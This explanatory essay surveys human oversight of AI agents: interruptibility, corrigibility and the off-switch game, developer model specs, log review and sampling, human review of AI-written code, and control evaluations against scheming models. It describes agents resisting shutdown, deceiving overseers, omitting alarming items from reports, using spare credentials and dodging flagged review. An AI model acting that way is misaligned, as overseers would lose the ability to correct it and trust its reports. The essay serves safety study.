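Whether a learner meets this definition can depend on one detail. Many learners keep an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step they move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward just received, *r*, and the discounted value of what comes next. In two standard methods the targets are

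Q-learning: *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Sarsa: *r* + *γ* *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *s*′ is the next situation and *γ* is the discount. Q-learning uses the best action available in that situation, whatever the agent then does. Sarsa uses the action it actually takes. If a person forces that action, the interruption affects Sarsa's estimate but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard conditions, and that a simple change makes Sarsa so too. The proof requires interruptions to leave the agent enough freedom to explore, and the guarantee holds only in the long run.

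The drawback is that the robot learns nothing from the shutdowns, so it keeps walking out into the rain. That is fine if its reward was right to begin with, as Orseau and Armstrong assume. But an engineer who halts an agent for doing the wrong thing usually wants it to learn from the halt.

Agents built on language models learn in other ways, but a similar bias could arise in training. If developers reward completed tasks and count interrupted ones as failures, training favors behavior that makes interruptions less likely. An agent could learn to work carefully, but also to leave anything alarming out of its progress reports.

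### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

An agent that plans ahead may resist being stopped even if it never learned to, because it will achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent can resist without a fear of death or a built-in survival instinct, as long as it has a goal and understands that a shutdown would keep it from achieving that goal.

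*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with correction. Such an agent tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as the shutdown button breaks, it tends to repair it or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or creates other agents, which must be corrigible too. This last requirement matters for any agent that hands work to other agents, because stopping only the first agent would leave the rest working.

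Soares and colleagues prove that the size of the reward causes trouble if we build such an agent in the obvious way, by rewarding it for shutting down when someone presses the button. For example, suppose the task is worth 10 to the agent if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that someone will. The agent can cut that chance to 10% by misleading its programmers, but this lowers the quality of its work, so the task is then worth only 9. If shutting down is worth 0, honest work has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and misleading the programmers has an expected value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent does better by deceiving them.

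Suppose the reward for shutting down rises to 20 and the agent can, for the same loss of task reward, alarm its programmers enough to make a button press 90% likely. The expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 for honest work, but 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9 for alarming them. The agent now gains by behaving badly enough for someone to press the button, which Soares and colleagues consider potentially very dangerous.

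If shutting down is worth exactly 10, the same as the task, the agent gains nothing from either trick and is indifferent to the button. Its programmers then have to keep the two values equal. Indifference also falls short of corrigibility, because an indifferent agent has no incentive to repair a broken button.

Soares and colleagues reject penalties for deception as well, because an agent that would gain from deceiving people still has a reason to look for a method that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They would rather build an agent that never has this incentive. In 2015 they had no design that met all their requirements, and they described the problem as wide open.

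### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a machine that aims to do what a human wants but is uncertain what that is. The machine can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. The human's decision gives the machine useful information, because an action the human allows is probably good and one the human stops is probably bad.

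Take an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the machine simply acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it drops the action, the value is 0. If a perfectly informed human decides, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = +6. The incentive to defer is the difference between this and the machine's best alternative,

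Δ = E[*π*(*U*) *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where *U* is the value of the action and *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human allows it. Here Δ is 6 − 0 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Human error weakens the incentive. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, blocking good actions and allowing bad ones equally often. Deferring is then worth 6 − 14*e*. With errors 10% of the time that is 4.6, and with errors 25% of the time it is 2.5. Above about 43% it is negative, and the machine does better to drop the action than to ask. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which people err mainly when little is at stake.)

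More worryingly, acting alone becomes more attractive as the machine grows more certain. The table keeps the same payoffs but varies the machine's estimate of how likely the action is to be good. Dropping the action is always worth 0.

| Estimated chance that the action is good | Act alone | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time | Defer to a human who errs 25% of the time |
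|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 | 6.25 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 7.4 |

When the machine is 60% confident, it should defer to any of these people. At 90% it should still defer to someone who errs 10% of the time, but not to someone who errs 25% of the time. At 99% it gains only by deferring to a perfect human, and the gain is just 0.2. With a human who errs 10% of the time, it should start acting alone at about 95%. This is sensible if the machine's confidence is justified. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But the calculation gives the same result for a machine that is confident and wrong.

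Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with too little idea of what people want is bad at helping them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of helpfulness grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from, which is a problem for agents on long, open-ended tasks.

Later work generalizes the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the machine might have and any pattern of human error, and reduces the machine's choice to five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) confirms that uncertainty about what the human wants is still necessary when human rationality is limited. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the problem to many steps, in which the agent chooses between acting alone and asking. The agent's incentive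 to ask comes from the rewards it has learned, not from built-in doubt about the human's wishes.

Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on uncertainty. They imagine a system that is meant to maximise people's internal satisfaction but doesn't know what produces it. The system would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain only about the means, so its uncertainty doesn't correct the programmers' mistake in how they told it to judge success. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the machine's real aim is whatever the human values, but giving a machine that aim is the hard part. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that if the machine can learn about its objective another way, it may do best to disable the switch, gather the information and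 decide for itself.

The game also assumes that someone is watching. The human sees the proposed action and responds, so permission to continue is evidence that the action is good. On an overnight run, silence may only mean that the engineer is asleep. A sleeping engineer allows good and bad actions alike, so if the agent treats silence as approval, leaving the switch available is worth −2 in the original example, the same as acting without one.

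### What developers ask of their models

Language models have no explicit table of payoffs for a designer to adjust, so developers write down how they want a model to respond to correction and train it accordingly. Anthropic announced such a document in *Claude's new constitution* in January 2026. Under it, Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic reasons that today's models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This addresses the weak point of the off-switch game, because a model with flawed values could be just as confident as one with good values, which makes its certainty a poor reason to override a person.

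OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgment for situations their instructions don't cover, but must remain faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomes a new section requiring models to actively support oversight, correction and shutdown. They should also make their actions easy to follow and report any sign that oversight has broken down. Another addition forbids models from getting around a restriction by delegating the work, which partly matches Soares and colleagues' demand that an agent's helpers be corrigible too.

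The Model Spec also limits how far a model may act on its own view of what is good for people. The model can warn a user who is about to send an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction that the user will regret it as the user's own decision. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* applies the same thinking to the company's goal of benefiting humanity, which it doesn't want its models to pursue autonomously. They should follow the chain of command, which runs from the Model Spec and OpenAI through developers to users. A model that pursued the good of humanity directly would have a reason to resist anyone it thought was in the way.

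Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page code should guide development from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, and requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that followed this code would have given up at the login error instead of searching for other credentials. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

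All three documents describe how the developers want their models to behave. Experiments on shutdown resistance and several incidents in 2026 have made it more urgent to find out whether the models actually behave that way.

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorized person should always be able to stop it in the middle of a task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). A company can do much of this through the harness, by ending the agent's programs and cancelling its credentials, whether or not the model cooperates.

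The company also has to decide who is authorized to stop the agent. Orseau and Armstrong specify that an agent should be interruptible only in the ways its designers have chosen, not by anyone at any time. If any message saying "stop" were enough, an attacker could send one to halt a hospital's scheduling system or leave a migration half finished. But if only one engineer can give the command, nobody can stop the agent while that engineer is asleep.

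## The case for checking the work afterwards

An engineer who sleeps through an agent's run can still read the log in the morning. Supporters of checking the work afterwards think this is usually enough, provided the agent had clear limits, the log is complete and the engineer can undo whatever went wrong.

Organizations control their staff in much the same way. A purchasing clerk might be allowed to spend up to $500 on an order without asking anyone. The clerk keeps the receipts, an accountant checks some of them at the end of the month, and the company returns goods it didn't want. If the clerk buys something dangerous and it hurts someone, the company is liable, which gives the company a reason to set sensible limits and pay accountants.

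Checking the work afterwards suits long tasks because an overseer can review a night's work in one sitting. The overseer can also see the results, whereas someone approving commands overnight has to predict what each one will do.

The comparison with staff has limits. Clerks behave well partly because they could lose their jobs, and they usually remember being told off. An agent has no job to lose, and it may repeat a mistake unless someone changes its instructions. The incentive to improve has to come from making the companies that build and use the agent liable, since they can change how it works.

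### Control without a person watching

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that discussions of AI control concentrate on two extremes, either leaving safety decisions to a well-trained model or having a person approve everything it does. They expect universal approval to fail in most settings because it gives up much of the benefit of automation. Either the person would start approving actions without checking them, or the system would lose to a less safe competitor.

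They describe many methods between these extremes, mostly from older branches of engineering. Auditors can assess a system periodically. A circuit breaker halts operations when some measure passes a preset threshold, and a fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state. Under the principle of least privilege, each user or program gets only the access it needs. Designers can also make actions reversible, or prove mathematically that critical code meets its specification. For an overnight migration, an engineer might have the harness halt the run if the agent deletes more than 1,000 records, which makes it much safer to wait until morning to read the log.

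Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to encourage good control, because error-prone AI is bad for business, and they want regulation to fill the gaps. Meatpackers and steamboat operators once neglected safety because other people bore the consequences, and regulation made the companies bear them. They point out that Waymo, which has a strong safety record, leads the self-driving car market, while Cruise lost its license and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Three companies are too few to show that safety is generally profitable, though. A car crash is also much easier to trace to its cause than a bug an agent left in someone's billing software.

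Their optimism depends on the assumption that AI won't become meaningfully more capable than people with AI help. An accountant can check a clerk's receipts because the accountant understands them. If agents produce work that even reviewers with AI help can't follow, inspection will offer much less protection.

### What a usable log contains

A usable log records each action's exact command and inputs, its result, the time and the account the agent used. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that writes a pending entry before an action starts, then changes its status to completed or failed. If the system crashes during a payment, a reviewer can see from the pending entry that the money may have gone out.

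The log also needs whatever someone would use to reverse the action, such as the previous version of a file or a payment's reference number. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, points out that the system has to record this information when it acts. Otherwise, the information may not be available later.

Even a complete log can be nearly unusable. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log ran to 7,230 words. Passi and Singh suggest letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it.

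Whoever reviews the work should know the subject well enough to judge the method, and should have time set aside to do it. Passi and Singh want organizations to decide in advance who may inspect logs, halt an agent, cancel its credentials or order a rerun. They also want companies to make access to logs a condition of adopting an agent, so that companies don't have to rely on the vendor's goodwill after an accident. Without such arrangements, the user may become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

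### One fly in place of many

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory whose staff were testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex perform ordinary research tasks. The staff ran each task under fixed conditions and examined the outputs, logs and failures afterwards, rather than watching the agents continuously.

One task used videos of fruit flies near a small light that went on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the group to compare the two. It produced a tidy file, and its final figures were close enough to the correct ones to pass. When the team reviewed the procedure, they found that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The figures passed because that fly's speeds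 happened to be close to the average.

Reading the record of the run revealed a shortcut that checking the output had missed. The same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer for another group of flies, and in new research there would be no correct answer to compare the result with.

Another error was harder to see. Agents had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. As a quick check, the lead researcher plotted the movements of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. But Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs, and the plot still shows the legs alternating. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to check that the labels line up with the video.

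Passi and Singh argue that asking the agent to explain itself is a poor substitute for such checks, because its explanation may be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Their examples come from one laboratory and from tasks designed as tests, so they show how review can fail but not how often.

### Which actions to read

An overseer can read everything an agent did in a short run. If the agent takes about 2,100 actions overnight, the overseer can instead read a random sample or pick out the riskiest actions.

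Suppose reviewers read a randomly chosen share *s* of the actions, and *k* of all the actions are faulty. Each fault has a probability of 1 − *s* of escaping the sample, so the chance that the reviewers see at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

| Share of actions reviewed | 1 fault | 10 faults | 100 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

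Sampling is therefore better at finding repeated behavior than rare disasters. If an agent looks for spare credentials 100 times, someone who reads 2% of its actions will probably notice, and can then search the log for the other cases. But that reviewer will almost certainly miss a single email that sends a customer list to an outsider.

The formula applies to faults only if reviewers sample individual actions. If they sample whole runs and all 100 faults are in one run, a 2% sample has a 2% chance of including them. The formula also assumes that reviewers recognize every fault they read. If they recognize only a share *d* of those faults, the *s* in the formula becomes *s* × *d*.

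Flagging actions by risk makes an overseer more likely to catch a disastrous one. Suppose the overseer has time to read 42 actions, and 20 of the 2,100 affect something outside the agent's workspace. The overseer could read all 20 and choose the other 22 at random. They would then be certain to read a disastrous email, but their chance of seeing at least one instance of a habit that appears in 100 of the remaining actions would fall from 87% to about 65%. That seems a good trade when a single email could do serious harm. But like a list of actions that need approval, flagging works only if the rule for choosing actions covers the harmful ones.

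### After a reviewer finds a fault

A reviewer who finds a fault should first prevent further damage, for example by cancelling the credential the agent misused. They can then search the log for similar cases, undo the effects, and change the agent's permissions or instructions before running it again.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes rollback as returning to an earlier checkpoint and taking a compensating action for each outside effect since then. For the migration, the engineer might restore the files as they were at midnight, refund a customer the agent had charged by mistake, and close an account it had opened with another company. Compensation may be incomplete, since a refund doesn't undo the harm to a customer whose rent payment failed in the meantime.

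*RAC* has developers pair tools with compensating actions so that the system can reverse each call. If a tool has no compensating action listed, the system treats it as having no side effects. This default is dangerous, because if a developer forgot to list the email tool, the system would treat sending email as harmless. Treating unlisted tools as irreversible would be safer.

A restored agent may also repeat its mistake, as Wang and colleagues found in their study of failed runs. *AgentRewind* (2026) tries to prevent this by restoring the agent's context and environment while keeping a memory of earlier attempts.

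*Always-On Agents* calls rollback "the rarest capability" among the systems it surveys, and finds that the ability to reverse outside effects such as payments and deletions is even rarer. Companies that rely on undoing an agent's mistakes may have to build much of that ability themselves.

### Work that is cheap or expensive to check

Some work is much easier to check than to do. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to read the proof, even if an agent spent days on it. A person only has to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem matches what they meant.

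Software is sometimes almost as easy to check. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects from a field report by OpenAI and academic partners. In one, agents rewrote STAR, a program that finds where fragments of genetic sequence belong in a genome. The team ran the old and new programs on 10,000 short sequences, and their results matched in more than 99.8% of cases.

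Comparing a new program with the old one can miss errors, though. When an agent rewrote the statistics package bayesm, it introduced a bug that such comparisons didn't reveal. The researchers found it only by running the new version on thousands of synthetic datasets with known answers. The Decoder also cites a METR study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

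The most demanding checks require a reviewer to understand the work almost as well as if they had done it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025. One said that even changing a font size took a long time because the agent had written the code. When developers asked an agent to fix something, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed other parts. Some saved time by treating the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, but that shortcut would have missed the substitution of one fly for the group.

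The developers reviewed code more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read every line that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but careful review may take nearly as long as writing the code, so the agent may save little time on the highest-stakes work.

### How well people review AI-written code

People who check finished code often miss defects and feel sure that they haven't. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The participants knew these checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

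In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required check, but often it was the wrong thing, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One program was meant to subtract refunds from a bill but ignored them. A charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the balance should have been zero. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

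Feedback may help. Participants fixed 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results for the first three tasks, although practice could explain some of the gain. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, and few participants were advanced programmers, so the 39% figure shouldn't be applied directly to professional reviewers. If it did hold for them, a 2% sample would have about a 55% chance of revealing at least one of 100 faults, instead of 87%.

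Many code changes at work get no human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests (code changes proposed for merging into the main program) as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. These figures imply that about nine times as many pull requests went without human review as before.

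The company relied increasingly on AI reviewers, which covered about 84% of pull requests by the end of the study. The share of changes that developers merged and the share they later reversed both stayed about the same. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures can miss hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain.

Public projects show even less visible human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents on the code-hosting site GitHub. Of these, 84% had no visible human review, though some people may have read the code without commenting. AI authorship may not be the reason, because in projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'.

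Review can also come late. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that, among Claude Code's pull requests with review records, the median wait for a first human review was 12.6 hours.

Reviewers' workload depends partly on what the agent's user sends them. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners, who mostly didn't object to AI-written code itself but wanted each change to have a limited scope, a stated reason, evidence beyond the automatic tests and a named person who would look after the code later. Rahman and colleagues call the absence of these things "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to make up for it. Estimates of the extra work vary. One study cited in the paper found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code, whereas He and colleagues found no extra rounds but about 20% more time between the first human review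 and merging.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents should take over inspection entirely. An agent can consider the whole file, its history and the tests together, and it works equally carefully at any hour. This would relieve the shortage of reviewers, but an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the agent whose work it checks.

### Irreversible actions, slow discovery and missing records

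Some harm can't be undone, however quickly a reviewer finds it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which classifies agent actions by reversibility, doesn't treat restoring a local file as proof that a disclosure has been undone. Only a small share of agents' actions appear to be irreversible, but they are often the ones that matter most.

Supporters of reviewing work afterwards propose delaying the effects of such actions. In a staging area, an agent works on a copy, and nothing reaches customers until a person releases it. Pull requests work this way when a person has to merge the code. With delayed execution, the system holds an action for a set time, for example by keeping emails in an outbox for an hour or deleted files in a trash folder for 30 days.

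A delay helps only if someone checks the work before the delay ends. If people took as long to look at delayed emails as they take to look at Claude Code's pull requests, most of the emails would be sent before anyone had read them. Staging avoids this problem because the work is held until a person releases it, but that release is a form of prior approval. The person makes one decision about a whole night's work, with the test results available, which is much more practical than approving 2,100 actions. They may still approve it carelessly. At the company He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without any comment.

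Slow discovery is a problem even for reversible mistakes. If an agent makes a certain mistake once a day and reviewers read 2% of its actions, they will take 50 days on average to find it. If they recognize the mistake only 39% of the time when they see it, they will take about four months. By then, colleagues may have built on the faulty work, and undoing it would damage their work too. A phased release like Checkly's limits how many customers a mistake reaches, and alerts on running totals can reveal gradual losses. Reviewers can also check more often, though this takes more of their time.

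It can also be hard to tell from a log what an agent failed to do. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) tested AI models as reviewers of coding agents' work. Given only the list of changes, GPT-4.1, an older model, caught 27% of the omissions in one set, and providing the full log didn't solve the problem for any model tested. With structured evidence about what was missing, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of defects but also rejected 86% of acceptable changes. Human reviewers probably face a similar difficulty, since a list of edits doesn't show which edits are missing. The coding agents' own reports revealed 19 of 24 omissions that the researchers had planted, but an overseer can rely on such reports only if the agent is honest.

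To guard against false reports, the harness and outside systems should write the log and store it where the agent can't change it. In the simulated software company, a server log that identified accounts by a permanent number would have shown which account was using the name "Alex Turner", whatever the agent reported.

Accurate logs offer less protection against a scheming model. If it knew which kinds of action overseers flag for review, it could cause harm through other kinds. It couldn't predict which actions a random sample would include, but if one harmful action were enough, reviewers who read 2% of the log would miss it 98% of the time.

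## The case for safeguards that hold even if the model is deceptive

An agent could meet all three of the standards so far even if it behaved well only while someone was checking it. It would propose harmless actions for approval, halt when told to and leave an orderly log for later review. The fourth and most demanding standard requires a developer to show that the safeguards around a model would prevent serious harm even if the model were trying to cause it.

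Supporters can favor this standard without believing that the model is deceptive. A bank may require two people to open its vault without suspecting either of them. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, the main published argument for the standard, compares it to the practice of companies that take security seriously. They assume that some employees are working for someone else, because limiting what a disloyal employee can do is easier than making sure there are none.

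### "Would not" and "could not"

A developer can argue that a model would not try to cause serious harm, or that it could not succeed if it tried. Redwood Research calls the first line of defense alignment and the second control. A scheming model causes a catastrophe only if both fail, so

P(catastrophe) = P(model schemes) × P(it succeeds, if it schemes).

If there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming and a 5% chance that a scheming model would succeed, the chance that it schemes and succeeds is 0.5%. To get the risk that low by relying on alignment alone, the developer would have to be 99.5% sure that the model wasn't scheming.

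Current methods can't provide that much confidence, because a scheming model has an incentive to behave well when tested. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is scheming, and runs a behavior test that an honest model always passes. If a scheming model would recognize the test and pass it 95% of the time, a pass lowers the developer's estimate only to about 9.5%.

Whether a model could succeed depends on its abilities, which are easier to measure than its aims. This is why Redwood Research thinks developers can meet the standard without a fundamental breakthrough, at least for the first AI systems capable enough to speed up safety research substantially. A scheming model might do badly on ability tests on purpose, so testers train the model to do the harmful task as well as it can, instead of simply asking it to try.

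### How a control evaluation works

Testers begin by deciding which models to distrust. Redwood Research proposes distrusting any model capable enough to be plausibly scheming, because testers can confidently rule out scheming today only when a model lacks the ability to do it. Redwood judged GPT-4 to be below that level of capability.

The developer then specifies the harm to prevent and the safeguards to test. For an overnight migration, the harm might be that the agent gives an outsider access to the customer database, and the safeguards would include the agent's permissions, the test suite and the engineer who reviews the code. A testing team, or red team, looks for the best strategy a hostile model could follow and measures how often that strategy would work.

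The result that matters is the worst one. If the team tries three strategies that succeed 0%, 1% and 12% of the time, that is 12%, because a capable scheming model would choose the third. The number of attempts matters too. If a strategy fails all 50 times it is tried, its true success rate could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

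Testers also measure how much the safeguards reduce useful work, since a harness that blocked every action would be safe but useless. They run ordinary tasks under the same safeguards and count how many the agent still finishes. An engineer might accept safeguards that cut the worst result from 12% to 2% if the agent still completed nine out of ten migrations, but probably not if it completed only three.

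Redwood Research counts it as a success when the safeguards catch the model before it causes a catastrophe, even if they didn't stop it from trying. Catching a model in the attempt is strong evidence of a serious problem, which makes a shutdown much more likely. But this assumes managers would act on the evidence, even though they might have to withdraw a profitable system because of one alarming log.

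A passing test result applies only to the model, safeguards and kind of work that the team tested. If the engineer gives the agent doing the migration a new tool or a password for the live database, the old result no longer applies.

### What developers have adopted

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both put versions of this standard into their safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle severe risks from their models. In both frameworks, whether the standard applies depends at least partly on what the model can do.

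Google DeepMind (2025) first addressed the risk of a system "deliberately undermining human control" in a February 2025 update to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.0, published that September, still called its approach exploratory and had no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The current version (Google DeepMind, 2026) applies once a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company must then periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk uses inside Google. If AI begins to accelerate AI development substantially, the company must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

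Google DeepMind's June 2026 AI Control Roadmap covers agents used within Google. The company treats these agents as potentially misaligned, much like employees who might go rogue, to provide "assurance even if alignment is imperfect" (Shah and Flynn, *Securing the future of AI agents*, 2026). It requires stricter safeguards as models get better at avoiding detection and causing harm. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), the company assumes possible misalignment for planning purposes and says that truly dangerous autonomous agents don't exist yet.

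Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that certain AI systems won't commit "sabotage leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". The recommendation covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are autonomous and devious enough to make catastrophic sabotage plausible. For now these are mainly agents inside AI companies, where they could influence how their successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation itself but doesn't guarantee that it will.

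Anthropic started writing such arguments before its rules required them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold then in force, but making that decision had come to depend on more subjective judgments than the company liked, so it published a sabotage report anyway. That report, which METR (2026) reviewed, considers eight routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of future models, and estimates how much various factors reduce the risk from each. By August, Anthropic had raised its risk rating from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

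Neither framework requires proof that a model could not succeed. Anthropic accepts restricted access, monitoring and tests of whether a model can commit sabotage unnoticed, but also evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive. Google DeepMind can accept the risk at its first threshold if it judges that a model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. Combining the two kinds of evidence makes sense when both are uncertain, but if the model is scheming, evidence about its tendencies is weak and only the evidence about its abilities and the safeguards would still support the case.

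Public bodies have so far taken up the standard less directly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) reports that companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. But a law can require a company to have a safety framework without requiring the company to assume that its models are deceptive.

### How far to trust a pass

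Critics object that a control evaluation depends on the skill of its testing team. If the team misses a strategy that the model would find, the safeguards pass the evaluation even though the model could get around them.

Redwood Research replies that the team has large advantages over the model. The team has more time, knows the safeguards in detail, and can fail and try again, whereas a model caught once may not get a second chance. But if an evaluation put a scheming model's chance of causing a catastrophe below 1%, Redwood Research would still expect the true figure to be more like 5% to 20%. With a 10% chance that the model is scheming, that correction would raise the estimated overall risk from under 0.1% to between 0.5% and 2%.

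A test may also cover less than readers assume. In April 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later, it corrected the report to make clear that its red team had tested one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system.

Safeguards can also fail for ordinary reasons, without any scheming by the model. The Next Web reports that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons didn't run on contractors' chats for eleven months. An evaluation based on the assumption that the filters were running would have missed this. In a separate lapse, the company's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during testing, and nobody noticed until a later review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, cites this lapse to question the company's confidence that it would notice a misbehaving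 model.

Mowshowitz also doubts that ruling out eight routes to catastrophe rules out the rest, because developers prepare for the routes on their list and a real failure may take a different one. This is a good reason to treat a passed test cautiously, but testing is still useful because when a team gets past the safeguards, the developer learns about a real weakness and can fix it. Companies test their defenses against human hackers for the same reason, even though the testers may miss something.

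It also matters who does the testing. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an outside assessment of the framework, criticizes it for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small unauthorized operation but not make it very hard to shut down. This kind of outside review has limits too. The companies could withdraw without anyone announcing it and could redact their own non-public information, and METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with them affected some of its decisions.

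Another objection is that some safeguards are themselves AI systems. The computer scientist Dawn Song told Axios that oversight breaks down if a monitoring model protects the model it is supposed to watch. Testers can allow for this by assuming the monitor is hostile too, but that makes the test much harder for the safeguards to pass.

### When the result expires

A passing test result also goes out of date. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will roughly triple in six months, and a test from January may reveal little about the model a company is using in July. Developers can repeat the test for each substantially more capable model, but that takes skilled testers and may delay a release.

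Repeating the test won't work forever. Control only works if people and the weaker AI systems they trust can check the work of stronger ones. Redwood Research accepts that the gap in ability will eventually become too large for this, and that developers will then need models that don't scheme. Shah and Flynn expect a similar problem with monitoring, which today relies on reading a model's written reasoning. As models learn to hide their reasoning, Google DeepMind may have to inspect their inner workings instead.

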